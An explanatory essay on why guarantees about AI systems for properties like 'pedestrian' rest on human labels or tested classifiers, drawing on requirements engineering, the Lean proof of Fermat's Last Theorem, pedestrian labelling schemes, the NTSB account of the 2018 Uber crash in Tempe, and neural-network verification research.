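# Whether guarantees about AI systems must rest on human labels or tested classifiers when the property has no formal definition

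## What a proof needs before it can say anything about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have applied it to compilers, cryptographic code and the cores of operating systems. Many people would like equally strong assurance about AI systems, for example that a self-driving car brakes for pedestrians or that a chatbot does not deceive its user. But a proof works on mathematical statements, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of a pedestrian or of deception. Guarantees about such properties therefore tend to rest, at some point, on people's judgements about examples or on a trained model whose accuracy somebody has measured, though it is less clear that they have to.

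A formal specification states required behaviour in a mathematical language, precisely enough for a person or a program to check a proof against it. A proof is a chain of logical steps from definitions and axioms to a conclusion. A guarantee is a claim that holds for every case in a stated set, or with a stated probability, provided its premises are true. The microkernel seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C, has a guarantee that its code does what its specification requires for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) cite seL4 in *The proof is in the spec* as evidence that such results are feasible. They also explain that a checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, but that no proof checker can determine whether the mathematical model matches the real code or whether the specification expresses what people wanted.

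Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably satisfies this specification. The proof is correct, but the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, and checking the proof more carefully will never add it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and instead say which properties somebody verified, and of what.

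### A theorem with every term defined

Fermat's Last Theorem is about as favourable a case as exists. It fits on one line: for natural numbers a, b and c, none of them zero, and any exponent n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics for the proof-checking language Lean, contains a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean or Mathlib defines every term in that statement, including natural numbers and exponentiation.

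In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has some 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean during the run beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though the proof builds on existing libraries. Nobody needs to read the proof to trust the result. A program called comparator confirmed that the theorem Claude proved has the same statement as Mathlib's. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who began a multi-year community effort to formalize the theorem, reports in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, that he compiled the code and ran comparator himself, and it checks out.

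Comparing the statements matters because small changes turn the theorem into a different claim. According to an older copy of the Mathlib page, at HepLean, the same formula is false for real numbers when n = 3, since 1³ + 1³ = (∛2)³, and false for natural numbers when n = 2, since 3² + 4² = 5². The traditional wording, with positive integers, also differs slightly from Mathlib's, but Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* file deduces one from the other. Mistakes in translating prose into logic often involve a symbol that ranges over the wrong things.

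The Fermat result still has empirical premises. An empirical premise is a statement that a guarantee assumes without proof, on the basis of observation or testing. Lean's documentation for comparator lists several, including that the kernel (the small program that checks each step) is correct, that the sandbox around the untrusted proof holds, and that the operating system and hardware work. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid but passed because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An attacker could exploit the bug even when comparator was in use, according to the release notes for the repair (Lean, 2026). A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, and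 Anthropic ran nanoda on the Fermat proof as well.

A few weeks later, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a bogus proof that exploits a string function whose compiled code disagrees with its logical definition. Printing the axioms that proof depends on reveals the problem, because the list includes an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. People do check such premises as well as the theorem, but none of these premises concerns the meaning of a word in the theorem.

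### Words that no library defines

The specification "The car brakes for pedestrians" also fits on one line. An engineer can write Pedestrian(x) in Lean, but Mathlib has no definition of a pedestrian. "Pedestrian" is therefore a ground term, which is a word that no other word in the specification defines and that gets its meaning from observation or judgement.

The standard treatment comes from software engineering. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) ties ground terms to the world through designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that draws on their paper, defines a designation as "an informal description of the meaning of an atomic formal term". The important word is "informal". Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) gives the example of a warehouse that stocks widgets. He designates a stock movement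 as an event e in which, at time t, m widgets enter the warehouse (or leave it, if m is negative). He then defines the expected stock as the sum of all movements so far. If 100 widgets came in and then 30 and 20 went out, the expected stock is 50, by arithmetic alone. The actual stock, the number of widgets in the building, needs its own designation, and somebody has to go and count. If the count is 48, the definition of expected stock still holds. The assertion that expected and actual stock always agree, in other words that nobody steals widgets, is a separate empirical premise, and it is false.

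The car has the same structure. Jackson separates the requirement R, a wish about the world, from the specification S, which in his narrower usage mentions only what the machine can sense or control, and from the assertions E about how the world behaves anyway. The aim is to show

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows by deduction from E and S together. Let R be that the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who is standing in its path 20 metres ahead. Let S be that the car never exceeds 10 metres per second and applies full brakes within half a second of its detector's output "pedestrian". Let E be that full brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared, and that the detector gives that output whenever a pedestrian stands in the path 20 metres ahead. The car then travels at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before it brakes and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. It stops with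 at least 5 metres to spare, and R follows.

The proof would still be valid if "pedestrian" were replaced with "mailbox" throughout, because no step uses what a pedestrian is. Only the assertion about the detector connects the proof to people in the road. Engineers can check the brakes with a tape measure and a clock, but to check the detector, they need somebody or something to decide whether a pedestrian was there in each of a large number of scenes.

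Jackson thinks the mapping between words and things always contains some error, however careful the designation, and that the claim that a system meets its requirement cannot be more accurate than that mapping. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a warning. A valve was open, but the panel light that was supposed to show whether it was shut actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it.

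### Why a property may resist specification

Not every ground term is troublesome. Several quite different obstacles can leave a property without a usable definition, and they call for different remedies.

One obstacle is that nobody has defined the property in terms of the system's inputs. A dictionary can define a pedestrian as a person travelling on foot, but a driving system receives numbers. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, and nobody has written a formula that picks out exactly the lists that show a person on foot, although a child can sort the pictures. A trained neural network is a long formula over those numbers, but if its output were the definition, every mistake it made would count as correct.

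The concept itself may also have no precise boundary. For words with familiar borderline cases, a stipulation helps. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, suggest that people could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have a further weakness, which he called open texture, meaning that neither the established use of the word nor the facts decide certain cases that nobody has yet met. His example was a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. People cannot stipulate answers for such cases in advance because they do not know where the cases will arise. Jackson's paper contains a practical example. He designates "mother" as genetic mother, to exclude stepmothers and settle cases of surrogacy, but concedes that genetic engineering might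 one day give a child more than one genetic mother.

How far open texture extends is disputed. Shapiro and Roberts report the common view that terms for natural kinds, such as "gold", do not have it, because science will eventually discover where the boundary lies. This seems to help little with "pedestrian" or "harmful", which do not look like kinds for science to discover.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had read, similarly observed that the word "game" covers board games, ball games and solitaire, though no single feature makes them all games. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found some experimental support for this. People in her studies rated a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. When she and Carolyn Mervis had people list the attributes of items in categories such as furniture,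 hardly any attribute applied to every item, and the items people considered most typical shared the most attributes with the rest. This is weaker evidence against definitions than it may appear, because Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition.

People may disagree about what a property means. Jackson observes that "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and to one speaker at different times. Each speaker might have a definition precise enough for a proof, but others would still have no reason to accept it, and more precision would not give them one. Some person or institution has to choose a definition, and the guarantee then covers the property as they understand it.

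Finally, the property may depend on facts that are absent from the input. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The rule is easy to write in logic, but no machine with ordinary lift equipment can follow it, because the buttons and sensors don't identify who pressed what or who left. A chatbot has the same problem when the right answer to a question about drug doses depends on whether the user is a nurse. This problem is different from open texture, though the two are easy to confuse. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann himself for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Whether the passenger left is a question of fact, which a better sensor would answer. What to call the radioactive gold is a question of meaning, so no sensor would settle it.

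Lacking a formal definition is different from being undecidable, a term that discussions of AI verification sometimes use loosely. A property is undecidable when it has an exact definition but no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can answer this, although a proof is easy for many individual programs. "Pedestrian" has no exact definition, so there is no statement to prove, even though people can usually tell at a glance whether something is a pedestrian. The published impossibility theorems about verifying AI systems must also start from a defined property, because a theorem needs an exact statement.

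### Labels, tested classifiers and the question they raise

When a property has no formal definition, people usually collect judgements instead. A human label is a person's recorded judgement of whether an example falls under a concept, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. A labelling guideline is the written instructions that tell labellers how to decide, for instance, whether a person on a skateboard counts. A classifier is a trained model that assigns inputs to categories, and a tested classifier is one whose error rates somebody has measured on labelled examples. If a classifier misses none of 1,000 pedestrian images drawn at random, its true miss rate on such images is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is a respectable guarantee, but it depends on the labels being right and on the images on the road resembling those in the test.

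Labels help with some obstacles more than others. They work well for concepts that people recognize easily but cannot define in pixels. For borderline cases, the labelling guideline sets the cutoff, as the 1.835 metres does, and where people disagree, it records whose view prevailed. If the input lacks the deciding fact, a labeller who sees only that input is guessing too.

Jackson's discipline gives a reason to think that every guarantee about a property with no formal definition must rest somewhere on human labels or tested classifiers. Every term in a description is either defined through other terms or designated, and the chain of definitions must end in designated terms, each with an informal recognition rule that someone or something must apply. But his own examples suggest alternatives. A keyboard's circuitry supplies an objective criterion for whether a key went down, so nobody has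 to label keystrokes. He finds "flight" too vague to designate, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts, so he designates planes, take-offs and landings instead and defines a "trip" as what lies between a take-off and the same plane's next landing. An engineer might similarly guarantee a measurable property of an AI system in place of the undefined one. The proof's basic terms would then be reliably recognizable, but someone would still have to judge whether the substitute is close enough to what people wanted.

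## Recognizing a pedestrian: labelling guidelines and the 2018 Tempe crash

Companies build driving software without a definition of "pedestrian". They pay people to draw boxes around the pedestrians in many recorded scenes, train a neural network to reproduce the boxes, and measure how often it fails on scenes not used in training. The labelling guideline and the labellers' judgement therefore determine what the word means. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The public record of the crash shows, to a tenth of a second, how the car's software classified her and what path it predicted for her as a result.

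### Why engineers do not write a rule over pixels

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) say it is evidently impossible to specify correct classification of pedestrians in a formal and non-statistical way, at least in a form that tools for verifying neural networks could analyse. They do not prove this, and could hardly do so without a definition. Their workaround, which they tried on lane markings, still relies on statistics because it trains a second network on labelled images.

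Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, suggest a reason in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They point out that designers can describe an intersection in terms of lanes, traffic lights, road users, weather and lighting, but at the level of pixels the possible combinations are practically infinite, so a detailed specification is impossible.

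Whether a pedestrian was there is a fact about the street, and the pixels in an image are only evidence of it. A life-size photograph on the side of a van can produce the same pixels as a person, so a rule that used only a single image would get one of the two wrong. The large number of possible images can't alone be the obstacle to a formal definition. If each of the roughly 6.2 million numbers in a high-definition colour image can take 256 values, the count of possible images has about 15 million digits. But there are infinitely many lists of numbers, and a specification of sorting covers them all in a line or two, because being in order is a relation among the numbers themselves.

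In practice, data take the place of a specification. Abrecht and colleagues write that a network's intended properties are given implicitly, by the data and by training choices such as the network's architecture. They consider this an advantage because the method works for problems that nobody can specify in detail. But a million labelled images define the right output only for those images, while a specification of sorting defines it for every list. Two networks can therefore score equally well on the same test and, as Abrecht and colleagues note, fail on completely different inputs.

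### Who counts as a pedestrian

Someone still has to tell labellers which objects belong to each class. *nuScenes* (2020), the paper on a public dataset of driving scenes from the United States and Singapore, describes labels in 23 classes. For a public object detection competition, it merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, leaving 10. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility", a class for small vehicles such as scooters, become "void", meaning the competition does not score them.

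The 10,000 threshold only partly explains this result. nuScenes has about 208,000 boxes around adults, but only 2,066 around children, 727 around police officers and 503 for wheelchairs. Police officers were kept, though they are nearly as rare as wheelchairs, because somebody judged that a police officer is similar to any other adult on foot and that a wheelchair is not. This may be sensible for training a detector, since a person in a wheelchair has a different outline, but it also means that a detector can miss every wheelchair user in the test without lowering its score.

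Scale AI supplied the annotations for nuScenes, according to the dataset's publisher, the driverless-car firm Motional. Scale AI's own documentation lists a different set of categories for customers. One of them, "Pedestrian with Object", covers people holding something large, pushing a bicycle, cart or stroller, or riding a scooter or skateboard. Scale AI's scheme therefore treats a skateboarder as a kind of pedestrian, while nuScenes does not score skateboarders. Abrecht and colleagues use the electric scooter as their example of an unforeseen road user. Many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, so a detector would generally classify them as pedestrians. This resembles Waismann's worry about cases that arise after people have settled how to use a word, although here a revised guideline and some new labels can resolve the problem.

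Datasets also differ in how they label cyclists. In nuScenes, the presence of a rider is an attribute of the bicycle, according to documentation from the annotation platform Supervisely. The public dataset from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, labels cyclists in camera images as a separate class from vehicles and pedestrians. Its more detailed segmentation labels include separate classes for "bicyclist" and "bicycle". Under those labels, a woman walking beside her bicycle would presumably be a pedestrian next to a bicycle, while under Scale AI's categories she would be a single "pedestrian with object". Labellers need an extra rule for her under a scheme that treats the rider as an attribute of the bicycle.

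Guidelines also need rules for mannequins in shop windows, faces on posters, reflections in glass and passengers visible through a windscreen. Hardly anyone disagrees about what these things are, but a labeller may be unable to tell a distant mannequin from a person. The right label also depends on what the car will do with it, so a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" would not settle it. A car should ignore a mannequin in a shop window, but it should probably brake for one lying in the road.

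### How far the labels can be trusted

A test of a classifier is only as reliable as the labels it uses. Abrecht and colleagues warn that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. They cite a tool by Daniel Kang and colleagues that found several types of labelling error in private and public driving datasets. They also call perfect labelling an elusive goal, partly because people write the specifications that labellers follow.

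In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then asked crowd workers to check them. Drawing boxes in traffic scenes is a different task, so their estimate gives only a plausible order of magnitude for driving data.

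Even a much smaller rate of labelling errors matters when the target miss rate is very low. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the labellers overlook 100 of them, mostly people in dark clothes at night. A detector that misses the same 100 and finds everybody else has a measured miss rate of zero and a true miss rate of 1 percent. If the detector finds those 100 people, the test counts 100 correct detections as false alarms. The usual confidence intervals don't account for these errors, because they cover only the uncertainty from sampling test images and assume the labels are correct.

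Labellers and detectors seem to have trouble in the same conditions. *nuScenes* reports that objects with poor visibility at night are harder to annotate, and it uses both camera data and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, for labelling. The paper also tests three detectors on the night scenes alone, using average precision, a score that rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects and raises fewer false alarms. Compared with the full validation set, average precision at night was 36 percent lower for the lidar detector and 55 and 58 percent lower for the two that used cameras. These detectors are old and newer ones do better, but a single average over day and night would still hide a difference of this kind.

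The choice of which objects to count can matter even more. A lidar detector in the nuScenes paper scored about 1 percent on bicycles, but 30 percent when the authors counted only bicycles on roads and sidewalks. They think this is because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden. Either score could be correct for its purpose, but anyone who wants a guarantee about bicycles in traffic needs to know which bicycles the test included.

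### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at about 39 miles per hour and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

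The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat failed to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The board also named Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a further factor.

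The driving system detected objects with radar, lidar and cameras, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from its tracked positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the system could predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using that object's earlier positions to predict its path.

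The system recorded the following classes and predictions for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the left lane and stationary |
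| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The rules led the system to mispredict Herzberg's path as she walked across the road from left to right. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the lidar registered an unknown object, which the system treated as new, with no earlier positions and no goal. At 4.2 seconds the class became "vehicle", and the system treated the object as new again. The class then stayed the same long enough for the system to use a short history and a goal, and by 3.9 seconds it predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the left lane. Over the next second or so the class switched several times, and each switch erased the history. The change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds erased it again, and a tenth of a second later the system predicted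 that the bicycle would also travel along the left lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to withhold braking for one second in such cases, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres and expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. The operator received no alert during that second. When it ended, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, and the design did not permit hard braking only to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

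### Wrong class or wrong assumptions

The NTSB gives two explanations for the misclassification that do not quite agree. In the factual part of its report, it writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and lists the missing jaywalking goal and the lost tracking history as separate reasons the system predicted her path incorrectly. The second explanation fits the described design better, since the system applied the crosswalk rule when predicting paths, after classification.

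On that reading, perception succeeded in locating her but failed to classify her correctly. The system never assigned the right class, although "bicycle" was at least half right. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. In the camera recordings, her white shoes and then her bicycle's wheel rims appear only about two seconds before the collision, though the street was brighter than the video suggests, according to the NTSB. The system had usable information about where she was, but its path-prediction rules discarded much of it.

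Better use of those positions might have been enough to avoid the crash. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds beforehand, travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber's limits allowed the system to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with the deceleration rising by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping within those limits would have taken roughly 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained, and the car needed about 27 even if the permitted braking had started at full strength. This rough arithmetic ignores delays in the brakes, but it suggests that a correct path prediction at the time of the first "bicycle" label would have left room to stop, however the system classified her.

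The assumption about crosswalks was a different kind of mistake. It was an empirical premise that people on foot do not set out to cross in the middle of a block. Uber had evidence that this was false. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, the operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing midblock, and their training covered jaywalkers. No number of correctly labelled pedestrians would have corrected the premise, because the labels identified pedestrians without recording where they go.

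There is also evidence that the technology of the time could have recognized her. Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

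After the crash, Uber let the system predict that pedestrians might jaywalk, kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second suppression. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that moment. This is weak evidence of general safety, because Uber ran the simulation itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes. The new software also included other changes, so the result cannot show how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from better use of positions.

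### A category that the law defines

Arizona's traffic law, as quoted by the NTSB, requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. It also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting "any pedestrian on any roadway", which includes jaywalkers. Uber's path prediction resembled the first rule because it assigned crossing as a goal only to people near crosswalks. But a rule about where people should cross doesn't reliably predict where they will cross.

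School buses are a clearer case, because US state laws specify when a driver must stop for one. Drivers must usually stop when a bus has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, though many states exempt oncoming traffic on a divided road. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. By December the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses there, and Waymo issued a recall to correct the software in just over 3,000 vehicles. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

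The law had already settled what counts as a stopped school bus, but the cars in these cases still drove past. Waymo said its car in Atlanta approached from an angle at which the lights and the stop arm were not visible. If so, the problem resembles Jackson's lift, whose sensors cannot detect which passenger got out, and neither a more precise definition nor more labels would solve it.

A school bus's own circuits control its lights and stop arm, so the bus could in principle broadcast by radio that its stop signals are on. A requirement that cars stop for that signal would then depend on a switch and a radio link, much as a keystroke depends on a keyboard's circuitry, and nobody would have to label pictures of buses. Cars would still need a classifier for buses without a transmitter.

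## Digits, stop signs and lane markings: what has been proved about image networks

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network gives correct outputs for every image in an infinite set, which no test set can cover. This is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed formula, and a program can work out what the formula does over a whole range of inputs at once. But nobody has a formula that picks out all images of a stop sign or a pedestrian, so researchers have tried three substitute sets: images close to one that a person has labelled, images that a second network accepts, and images that a generator can produce.

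### Images close to a labelled one

It is often possible to change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Certified robustness is a proof that none exist within a given distance of a given image. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), let y be its human label, and let f be the network. The proof establishes that

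f(x′) = y for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Every term in the formula has an exact definition, because the label is written into it. The guarantee is about digits, and not just lists of numbers, only if the label y is right for x and every image within distance ε of x shows the same digit. Both premises are empirical.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the second premise on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They examined a network by Zhang and colleagues that came with a proof that, for at least 87 percent of the test digits, it gives the right class to every image within a distance of ε = 0.4 from the digit.

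A change of 0.4 is large enough to nearly erase a white stroke. Lowering the stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raising the black background to 0.4 leaves only a faint trace beside strokes that are still at 1. At ε = 0.5, no network can meet the requirement for digits of different classes, because a uniformly grey image lies within that distance of every digit and the network can give it only one class.

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 test digits automatically. For each one, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits until one nearly matched the original, then moved the original's pixels towards that image by at most ε. They did this once with ε = 0.3 and once with ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of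 the people who judged the image agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Alteration | Share of images that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness does not explain these results. They made about 2,000 judgements of altered digits, or about five per image, so the verdict on any single image is rough, but the difference between 0 and 88 percent is far too large to be explained by that imprecision.

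The certified network behaved as its proof requires, giving the original label to 96 percent of the 100 automatically altered images for ε = 0.4. But people gave many of the altered images a different label, and the network's labels matched theirs on only 63 percent of these images and 12 percent of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct but point out that it does not guarantee 87 percent accuracy against changes of this size.

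Training for robustness seems to make the problem worse. When automatic alterations at ε = 0.4 changed how people read a digit, an ordinary network's output matched the new reading 51 percent of the time. Five networks built to resist small changes matched it between 8 and 27 percent of the time, though three of the five were not designed for changes of this size or type. A network whose output stays the same under large changes will also miss some changes that turn one digit into another.

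Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a perfect measure of distance between digit images is as hard to construct as a perfect digit recognizer, so trying to define the distance leads back to the original problem. Such a measure would always put two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. Anyone who had it could keep one example of each digit, assign every new image to the nearest example, and never make a mistake.

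A small radius avoids most of this trouble, because the second premise needs to hold only for tiny changes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks on small colour photographs with ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Nobody would see a different object after a change of that size, but the guarantee covers only images that look identical to the labelled one. For a new image from a car's camera, a program can prove that the network's answer stays the same under tiny changes, but it can't prove that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the image. Even the 87 percent is a test result on labelled digits, with a proof for each digit.

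### A second network in place of a definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a network to supply the missing term. In their example, a network f turns camera images into driving commands and must slow the car when a stop sign appears. Xie and colleagues would train a second network g to detect stop signs, and state the requirement as

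if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

They call g a specification network. Their assertion language, NESAL, borrows its form from the logic that Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969. An assertion consists of a condition on the inputs, a list of computations, and a condition that must hold afterwards. The stop-sign rule becomes

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

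In words, if both networks receive the same image and g outputs "yes", then f must output "decelerate".

To check a rule of this type, a program translates the networks f and g into equations, with one variable for each neuron's output. A neuron of the common ReLU type computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The program then adds the negation of the rule, which is that g(x) = yes and f(x) ≠ decelerate, and a constraint solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints together. Any solution includes an image that breaks the rule. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the rule holds for every image.

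The solver treats the specification network and the network being verified the same way, so Xie and colleagues could use an existing solver, Marabou, after extending it to accept several networks at once. The search is still hard because every ReLU neuron has two cases. One pair of their traffic-sign networks has 36 hidden neurons in f and 15 in g, which allows 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, combinations of cases, although a solver can rule out many of them without checking each one.

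Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on MNIST digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, which they shrank to 16 by 16 pixels. None of the tasks involved driving commands. In 100 of the tasks, one network had to output a particular class of digit or sign whenever another network detected it. Another 100 required two networks to compute nearly the same function.

The remaining 2,000 tasks all tested one property with different thresholds. Here g was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly when the input is unlike its training data. The property required f to classify an image with high confidence whenever g reproduced that image well.

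The solver proved the class rule for all the traffic-sign networks, a total of 50 tasks. It ran out of time on one digit task and found counterexamples in all the others. Xie and colleagues think there were many counterexamples because they did nothing in training to make the networks obey the rules. They believe the proofs succeeded because the sign images have low resolution.

When Xie and colleagues dropped the autoencoder condition, the solver often returned counterexamples that were images of random noise, and they could not find one that looked close to a real digit. With the condition, the counterexamples they show are recognizable. A developer looking for faults in f can judge such an image by eye, so g does not have to be very reliable for this purpose, but it has to be much more reliable to support a guarantee.

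### If the second network is wrong

Suppose g fails to detect stop signs that are partly covered with snow. The rule applies only when g outputs "yes", so the proof remains valid even if f accelerates past every one of these signs. If g also mistakes a red billboard for a stop sign, f has to brake for the billboard to pass verification, and a network that correctly doesn't brake will fail.

The two networks may also make the same mistakes. If both learned from photographs taken in summer, both may miss the snowy signs, and the solver will not detect the error. In the extreme case, someone could define g to output "yes" exactly when f outputs "decelerate", and the rule would then be provable for any f. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, but they do not mention separate training data for g in their own experiments.

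If g never outputs "yes", every f satisfies the rule. This possibility matters for the 50 successful traffic-sign proofs because their rule placed no condition on the image. It covered random noise as well as signs, and it would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed on all such images. The authors believe the proofs succeeded because of low resolution, and they may be right, but a g that rarely or never detects its class would give the same result. The paper reports neither the error rates of its specification networks nor how often they output "yes". A solver could rule out the worst case, a g that never detects its class, by finding one realistic image that g accepts.

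Cheng, Huang and colleagues had already used a similar construction in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), and worked out how much g's mistakes weaken the guarantee. In the stop-sign example, if γ is the probability that an image shows a stop sign and g misses it, then f obeys the intended rule with probability at least 1 − γ, because the proof covers every other case.

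This number can be misleading. Suppose one image in 100 shows a stop sign and g misses a tenth of the signs. Then γ is 0.001, and the guarantee holds for 99.9 percent of images. If g misses every sign, γ is still only 0.01, and the guarantee appears to hold for 99 percent of images even though f may ignore every stop sign. g's miss rate among images that show a sign is more informative. It is 10 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second, but measuring it requires labelled images.

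Cheng and colleagues studied a network, developed by Audi, that suggests the next point for a car to steer towards. To express "the road bends to the right", they trained a small classifier on labelled images, using values from the network's last layers as its input. They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the classifier detects a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight in that case. The proof assumed that the network's internal values stay within the range seen in the training data, which came from one stretch of a German motorway. They proposed a monitor that would warn when a value left that range.

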